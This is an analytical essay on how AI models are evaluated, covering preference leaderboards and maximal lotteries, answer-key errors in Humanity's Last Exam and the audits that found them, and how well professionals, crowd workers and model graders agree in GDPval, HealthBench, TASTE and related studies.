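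To avoid uneventful conversations, PRISM asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values and two on a subject that divides their community, as well as two on anything they liked. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a sliding scale. The models' ranks again depended on who was judging. Mistral's small 7B model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia. Ranks also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial questions and badly on ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. These shifts are larger than the average shifts in HUMAINE, but they are the most extreme cases, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from only 100 people were very noisy.

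Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three random rivals. The researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, but 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance among four models, and a model with that much support could still beat every rival in one-to-one comparisons.

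### Should there be one ranking?

Language may divide raters more than age does, but HUMAINE and PRISM could not test this because both worked in English. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each such vote another visitor made the opposite choice between the same two models. That much cancellation could occur even if all groups had the same tastes, since it would result if every pair of models split its votes 64 to 36.

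Their better evidence is that rankings fitted to votes in a single language or language family matched those votes much more closely than the global ranking did. Grouping votes by task helped little. Some of the improvement is probably overfitting, because the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models.

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with several rankings. They found five that together covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. But they count a vote as covered if any of the five predicts it well. By that measure, a ranking with large gaps between models, paired with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote. The five rankings are therefore useful only to a buyer who knows which one applies.

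*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a deeper problem, which is that majority preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose three equally large groups rank three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

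A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed rival. In the example, each model gets one third. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. Adding an identical copy of a model only divides that model's probability between the copies, so a developer gains nothing by entering duplicates.

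Plain maximal lotteries can still neglect a group. In the earlier census example, 49.2% of the population prefers A, so the lottery always picks B, and younger people receive a model that only 40% of them prefer. If the population were slightly younger, the lottery would always pick A. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose "robust" lotteries, which maximise the win rate in the group that does worst. In this example, the robust lottery picks A about 56% of the time and B about 44%. Neither age group's win rate then falls below about 46% against either model, compared with 40% for younger people if everyone gets B and 42% for older people if everyone gets A.

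The researchers tried this on HUMAINE's votes, dividing raters by ethnicity and by politics but not by age, where Petrova and colleagues had found the largest differences. When they guarded against larger changes in the mix of ethnic groups, the lottery spread over more models. On held-out votes, the worst-served groups did better and the best-served groups lost a little. That is evidence of real differences in taste, but the data are thin. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes across 15 models, or about 13 per pair. In a similar analysis of Arena's votes, their most striking reversal between languages rested partly on five comparisons in Chinese.

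A lottery also makes sense only if a company must choose a model without knowing who its users are. If the people in the example can pick their own model, 60% of younger people and 42% of older people will pick A and the rest will pick B, so everyone gets the model they prefer.

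## Humanity's Last Exam: errors in an answer key written by experts

If every question in a benchmark has one correct answer, a computer can grade a model's answers against an answer key, and differences of taste don't affect the score. But errors in the key make the score wrong, and very few people can check the answer to a really hard question. This has been a serious problem for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, built with the vendor Scale AI and released in 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from research mathematics to classical ballet.

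### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Leading models were already answering over 90% of the questions correctly on older tests such as MMLU, so the organisers asked specialists for questions that models could not answer. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

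Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a detailed explanation. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered the question, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the contributor's. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, according to the version of the paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these candidates. The private set can show whether a model has memorised the public questions.

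### What the reviewers had to check

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and one to three of them read each question in the first round. They checked that it was original, clear and hard enough, that a quick web search couldn't answer it, and that it had a single objective answer. A question on tenancy law, for instance, had to give a date, because laws change. Reviewers also checked that the models had really failed, since the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognize a correct answer.

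Reviewers did not have to solve the question. They had to check that the contributor's answer made sense as a possible response, unless they lacked the knowledge or solving the question would take more than five minutes. If an answer did not convince them, they could mark the question "unsure". In the second round, organisers and the most thorough reviewers graded questions mainly on difficulty and interest, and they could give any grade without anyone having confirmed the answer.

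The reason was probably cost. If a full check takes four hours, checking 13,000 questions would take 52,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Checking only the final 2,500 would have taken 10,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $1 million, which is twice the prize fund but feasible for a company with Scale's revenue.

### Why the filter collects mistakes

Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail them. As an illustration, take 1,000 submissions, of which 50 have a wrong key. Assume that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the contributor, so all 50 pass the filter. The number of sound questions that pass depends on how good the models are:

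| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of remaining questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

If models can answer 90% of the sound questions, about one in three of the questions that reach the reviewers has a wrong key, although only one in twenty submissions did. In general, if e is the share of submissions with a wrong key and a is the share of sound questions that models answer correctly,

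share of wrong keys after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of HLE's submissions had wrong keys. But only about 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 26% of the attempts that passed. Some attempts were probably reworded versions of earlier ones, which may make the problem worse, because a contributor who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may have made it ambiguous rather than harder.

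Good reviewing could reduce the share of wrong keys from 34% to 15%, but reviewers would have to reject two thirds of the questions with wrong keys while keeping all the sound ones. That would be hard to do when they are allowed to skip any solution that takes longer than five minutes.

After the release, the organisers looked for questions that models could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to find online. This was sensible, but like the original filter, it tended to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer found online would not match the key.

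### FutureHouse's 29% and the makers' 15%

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used Crow, its own literature-search agent, and independent specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of about 29% for wrong or misleading answers.

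Treating the 321 questions as a random sample of the chemistry and biology questions that specialists might write for such a test gives the 29% a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The doubtful 20% create more uncertainty, because counting them as faulty would raise the figure to about half.

An answer that contradicts published papers isn't necessarily wrong. Papers can be mistaken or out of date, and Phan and colleagues deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which may not appear in any journal. This is a fair defence of individual answers, but it is hard to reconcile with HLE's promise that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

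The makers ran their own audits with expert reviewers from leading American universities. They first examined 200 questions to find common faults, such as open-ended wording or answers that depended on rounding, and then removed or revised other questions that seemed likely to have them. In a new sample of 200, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, even after the contributors had a chance to reply. The margin of error is again about 5 points, so the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The paper lists its auditors as working for Scale AI, which had an interest in a low figure.

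In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the exam's makers found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a method they say is close to FutureHouse's. That 25% is within the margin of error of FutureHouse's 29%, so much of the apparent conflict between the two audits may come from how they counted disagreement.

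An example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that 15% of keys are wrong and that three reviewers check each question independently. Each objects to 80% of the wrong keys and, by mistake, to 5% of the right ones:

| A question counts as faulty if | Reported fault rate | Share of the reported faults that are real | Wrong keys missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 27% | 55% | 1% |
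| At least two object | 14% | 96% | 10% |
| All three object | 8% | nearly 100% | 49% |

The same reviewers can therefore report an error rate of 8%, 14% or 27% for the same questions, depending on how their objections are counted. Counting every question with a single objection finds nearly all the wrong answers, but almost half of the questions it flags are sound. This method is useful for choosing which questions to recheck, but it overestimates how many are wrong.

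A majority of reviewers can be wrong too. In several cases, one of the makers' reviewers knew of something that settled the question, such as a paper from decades earlier, and the others did not. Some reviewers objected because they misunderstood the format. Certain multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and a reviewer who expects a perfect answer may reject every option. Reviewers may also accept a wrong key because the contributor argues well and knows the subject better than they do. The 15.4% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of wrong keys.

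Phan and colleagues point out that doctors also often disagree on complex questions in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. But HealthBench grades open-ended answers, on which experts can reasonably differ, whereas HLE was supposed to contain only questions with one accepted answer. If experts dispute an HLE question, a model that gives a defensible answer other than the one in the key loses the point, just as a model with the correct answer does when the key is wrong.

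### Alibaba's repairs

In February 2026 a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a check of all 2,500 questions. The check had two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, while several leading models each tried the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think that it and its answer were sound.

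In the second stage, two teams of experts from separate suppliers independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions, without changing what each question was meant to test. Most were researchers with master's or doctoral training. Models generated further corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
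| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

More than 27% of HLE may be sound. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The second stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question about poetry that did not pass the first stage remained uncertain.

Two published examples show the range of faults. In one, a patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain, where that nerve begins. The other concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often the target would accept the draft's words if both were the same model. The answer in the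 key was less than always, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Alibaba's experts changed it to always, as the theory implies. The contributor had a point about real hardware, so the fault lay partly in the question, which did not specify theory or practice.

Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and tabulated the scores of seven. The "edited" columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed:

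| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
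| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the edited questions. For five of the seven models, the overall gain is 26% of the gain on the edited questions, as it would be if those questions made up 26% of the test and scores on the rest stayed the same. So Alibaba's team apparently corrected the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. This is well above the makers' figure of 15.4%, although some of the edits only fixed notation.

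The models ranked in the same order as with the faulty key, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. The errors therefore did not affect which of these models came out best, but they made all of them look less capable than they were.

After the repairs, every model scored higher on the edited questions than on the test as a whole. The selection effect would produce this result, because many of these questions had probably passed the original filter only because their keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the experts, who saw models' answers while making the repairs, sometimes adopted a plausible answer on which several models agreed. Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model, but the repairs could still have inflated the scores of models in general. A stricter test would have specialists correct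 a sample of questions without seeing any model's answer.

The repairs also weaken one of HLE's best-known findings, that models give wrong answers with high confidence. HLE measures this with calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers, given with high confidence, that the key had marked wrong.

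### What a wrong key does to the top score

If w is the share of questions with wrong keys, a model's score is

score = (1 − w) × accuracy on sound questions + w × rate of matching the wrong keys

If a fraction w of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer and never matches a wrong key scores 1 − w. That score would be 84.6% if all of the makers' 15.4% were errors. On the chemistry and biology questions, FutureHouse's figure implies a ceiling of about 71%. Mistaken criteria similarly limit scores on benchmarks graded with rubrics, such as Mercor's APEX benchmarks.

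This hardly mattered when HLE came out, because the best model in the original filter, o1, scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and by 12 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record with 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). A later ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the record is probably higher now.

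As scores rise, wrong keys account for more of the remaining failures. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, the shares are:

| Score on HLE | Accuracy on sound questions | Share of failures due to a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 9% | 17% |
| 25.3% | 30% | 21% |
| 55.5% | 66% | 35% |
| 75% | 89% | 62% |
| 84.6% | 100% | 100% |

At a score of 55.5%, about a third of a model's apparent mistakes would be correct answers. At 75%, most would be, so a developer who studied them to find the model's weaknesses would mostly find errors in the answer key.

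A score well above the ceiling would be a bad sign, because a model can exceed it only by matching wrong answers in the key. The model might share the contributors' misconceptions or have memorised the public questions and answers. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 84.6%, so either many of the disputed answers are right or those experts had an easier set of questions.

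Correcting the answer key raises the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Phan and colleagues have promised a separate, regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling, which leaves the original test unchanged. Anyone who quotes a score therefore has to give the version too.

### The Leipzig audit

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes a looser filter than HLE's. Five models tried each question, and a question could go forward even if three got it right. More of the sound questions therefore survived, so wrong answer keys made up a smaller share of the remaining set. The contributors received no payment for their questions, so they also had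 less reason to push through a doubtful one.

The audit had three stages. First, all contributors could read one another's questions and solutions alongside the models' answers, and their discussions exposed minor and major errors. A language model then reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. After contacting the authors, the organisers revised 12 questions and removed three. Finally, the authors rechecked every question that all the models had failed.

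HLE's filter accepted questions that no model could answer, while the Leipzig organisers took such failures as a reason to suspect the answer key. During the later test runs, authors corrected four more answers. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers, and one matched neither the model's answer nor the original key. The authors, the other contributors and the first automated review had all missed these four errors, even though specialists in the subject can usually settle who is right.

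Checking only the questions that models fail misses wrong answers in the key that the models happen to match, so nearly every correction raises scores. The Leipzig organisers reduced this problem by having a language model review all the submissions, but a model may well overlook a mistake that other models share. Having people recheck a random sample of the solved questions would help.

The Leipzig approach is also easier with 100 questions and responsive authors than with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 people. But larger projects can do it. Stump and colleagues report that Epoch AI used an AI-assisted review to check FrontierMath, its collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems, and found errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12.

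By September 2026 the best models solved 91 of the Leipzig questions in a single attempt, and only one question had defeated every model in every round. At that score, five wrong keys would account for more than half of the best models' failures. But there is less to check as models improve, because fewer questions remain unsolved, and each of those is more likely to have a wrong key.

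## GDPval and HealthBench: professionals, crowd workers and model graders compared

A developer can ask experienced professionals, cheaper crowd workers or another model to judge work that has no answer key, such as a sales forecast or a set of nursing notes. In 2025 OpenAI published two large tests, GDPval and HealthBench, that compared professionals' judgements with a model grader's. Other researchers have since compared professionals and model graders with crowd workers.

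### An hour for each comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields including law, nursing, journalism and property. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of them to write tasks. It then found other professionals in the same occupations to grade the work. OpenAI thanks its "vendor partners" but does not name them.

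A grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranked them, and explained the ranking in detail. One comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. OpenAI's main results cover 220 of the tasks. Each model tried every task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each and the median wages OpenAI used in its cost estimates, these comparisons would cost about $94,000 per model, and people with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median.

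The graders could sometimes guess where the work came from. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its name. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but left the style and content alone, because editing them would have changed the work being tested.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. It was strongest on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults, among other things, its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. So professionals reward presentation too, even when they have an hour to judge the work. Rewarding presentation is partly justified, because cut-off text makes a slide worse, but a buyer who cares mainly about correct figures needs the graders' explanations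 as well as the win rate.

These scores are out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked other professionals to review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label meant for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

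### How often the professionals agreed

OpenAI counted two graders as in full agreement if they gave the same verdict, and in half agreement if one chose a winner and the other chose a tie. On this measure, the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. InstructGPT's 40 raters, who had far less specialised knowledge and much shorter answers to read, agreed 72.6% of the time.

Expertise and time don't guarantee high agreement among graders. Two forecasts that each took a day to produce can differ in dozens of ways, and one manager may prefer the forecast with the clearer chart while another prefers the one with more cautious assumptions. OpenAI didn't ask crowd workers to grade the same work, so GDPval can't show how much the professionals' experience improved the ranking of the models.

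OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the professionals. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, which OpenAI describes as within 5% of human agreement. The professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Chance would produce 50% agreement, however, so the grader's margin over chance is 16 points, about three quarters of the professionals' 21.

Weak models such as GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, raise average agreement for both kinds of grader because graders are more likely to agree by chance when one side nearly always wins.

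The automated grader was least reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which the company would most like to use it on. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access and had trouble with fonts and sound. They offer the grader as a cheap approximation of expert grading, but still recommend human experts.

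### HealthBench's physicians

HealthBench divides the judgement into smaller parts. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field. The physicians wrote a rubric of separate criteria for each conversation. An answer might gain points under one criterion for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points under another for recommending a dangerous dose.

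Each of the 48,562 different criteria carries between −10 and 10 points, depending on its importance and whether it describes something good or bad. A model grader, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the points available.

OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Physicians decided whether answers met these criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with GPT-4.1's. It averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a grader could not do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where random verdicts would score about 0.5. OpenAI also measured how well individual physicians matched their colleagues. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

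Physicians must have disagreed fairly often for that to happen, even though they were judging one criterion at a time. The result supports using GPT-4.1 to apply criteria like these. It provides weaker support for the thousands of criteria that only one physician wrote, because the test did not measure whether a second physician would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same points.

According to the survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than their average. Worst-case performance matters in medicine because a patient receives one answer, not the average. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the best score was 32% at the launch in May 2025, and GPT-5 reached 46.2% that August. Models have improved much further since then, so GPT-4.1 is now weak compared with the models it grades.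 Replacing it would probably improve the verdicts, but OpenAI would have to regrade the old answers to keep the scores comparable.

### Empathy as experts and crowds see it

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 real text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three models rated the conversations on the same 21 questions, such as whether the helper had validated the other person's emotions.

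The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the values in its results table have a median of 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

In one conversation, the helper replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained people give the helper credit for meaning well, while experts judge the words.

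One group of crowd workers had an hour of training but still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, even on whether the helper had tried to explore the person's feelings. Averaging several workers' ratings, the other usual inexpensive remedy, did not raise agreement to the experts' level either, as would be expected if most of the workers are too generous in the same way.

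Expertise helped less when the evaluation question was vague. Experts agreed well on whether the helper had given advice or asked questions, which anyone can point to in the text, but less on whether the helper had shown understanding.

For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support had also rated the replies. On six of the nine, the crowd agreed with them more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Crowds may be better at recognising what comforts people, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who asked for support may both have given high ratings out of politeness.

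Whether to pay for experts depends on what the buyer wants to measure. A developer that wants its chatbot to follow good counselling practice needs evaluators who know that practice. If the developer wants to know whether users feel understood, the users are the best people to ask, and an expert may predict their feelings less accurately than another ordinary person would. The case for experts is strongest when the person harmed by a mistake can't detect it. For example, a patient usually can't tell whether a dose is right.

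### Why an average is easier to match than a person

In the empathy study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the 0.58 between two experts. But Gemini was compared with the median of all three experts' ratings, while each expert was compared with one other expert. A median or average is easier to agree with than one person's ratings because it removes some of each person's mistakes and personal preferences, so the higher kappa doesn't show that Gemini was as good as an expert.

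Suppose each of several raters gives the correct yes-or-no verdict 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. A majority of five is then correct about 90% of the time, and the rates of agreement are as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 62.5% |
| One rater with the majority of five others | 70% |
| A model that is right 75% of the time with one rater | 62.5% |
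| A model that is right 75% of the time with the majority of five | 70% |
| A model that is right 90% of the time with the majority of five | 82% |

The model that is right 75% of the time is exactly as good as a single rater, but its maker could still report that it agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 62.5% of the time. A fair comparison measures the model and the rater against the same target. GDPval does this by comparing both the automated grader and each professional with individual professionals.

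*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) also made a nearly fair comparison. The benchmark tests whether chatbots leave users in control, for instance by asking clarifying questions or correcting misinformation. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers with a rubric. To check its grades, 468 Prolific workers scored 900 of the answers, about five workers to each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the workers' average score, and 0.32 between each worker and the average of the others.

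Both figures use an average as the target, so averaging explains little of the gap. The last two rows of the table suggest another explanation, that o3's scores contain less random error than one worker's. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the rubric's introduction or reordered its contents, alpha between the versions stayed at about 0.9. A worker who misreads an answer or loses concentration will give different scores from the others even if they all have the same opinion.

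A grader can be consistent but wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes as the crowd workers will agree with their average more often than a specialist who gets everything right, so agreement alone can't show which grader is right.

Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers are not a source of truth. When they read cases on which o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to agree with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is some evidence in o3's favour, but the researchers had also written the rubric that o3 applied. They recommend evaluators with relevant expertise, such as teachers to judge whether a chatbot encourages learning.

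### When people and models stumble over the same texts

The instructions may also be the reason a model and a person disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated a classification task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control. The three, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts per study without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models did the same with identical instructions.

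In the seven studies on which the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed.

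Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and instructions, and that a model that differs from a person has not necessarily made a mistake. They tested this by rewriting the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Some of the increase in alpha probably came from the students classifying the same texts a second time, with rules they had written themselves. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

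Another 165 people, recruited online, classified 20 texts each. They too disagreed most on the texts that divided the students or the models, but they agreed with the students less than recent models did. This is consistent with the results on empathy, though the students were not trained experts in all 14 subjects. The students had also drafted the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that suits models.

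The study gives buyers a practical way to improve their instructions, which is to run several models over the material first and send the items on which the models disagree to people, who can then revise the instructions. This will miss any item that every model gets wrong in the same way, so people should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

### TASTE and the limits of model graders

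Models are much worse substitutes for experts when judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

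Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Scoring and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but stayed close to chance for those with weak or medium confidence.

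Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct these errors. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on future models, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Ten minutes of discussion will rarely settle these differences, some of which are legitimate.

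The benchmark keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This is a better filter than keeping the ratings closest together, as NVIDIA did, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone else agreed. But it selects the clearest cases, so the 77% doesn't measure how often researchers agree about proposals in general.

Even the 77% is partly reconstructed, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

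A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 attempts, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. All the other models tested in August scored within that range. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but it could be considerably smaller or larger than 17 points.

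Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. The instructions asked graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A developer could fix part of the problem by making the same change, although 18 pairs are too few to show how much.

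Commenters on the online post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals while the models could not. One author agreed that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a good reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time instead. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models did not benefit consistently. Another commenter thought that ten minutes was too short for the researchers and that the models should have had web search, so both might do better under realistic conditions.

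The proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote them and helped select the best, which removed many that a model could recognise as weak. The remaining proposals may differ mainly in ways that models have trouble detecting.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, which doesn't show whether the researchers chose well. Baig and colleagues cite other work that judges research ideas by later outcomes, such as citations or experimental results, but TASTE has no such outcomes to compare with. If a model and a researcher prefer different proposals, the researcher may well have the better judgement, but only doing the research could confirm it.

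## Mercor's APEX benchmarks: rubrics, and sellers that rank their customers

Models also grade the responses in APEX (the AI Productivity Index), Mercor's family of benchmarks on professional work, using rubrics that experts wrote. Mercor earns most of its money from companies whose models it ranks.

### How a task becomes a percentage

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version, which has 200 tasks split evenly between investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. Mercor interviewed candidates from its network for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best of them to take a test of one or two hours, in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. The 76 people who contributed tasks had an average of 7.25 years' experience.

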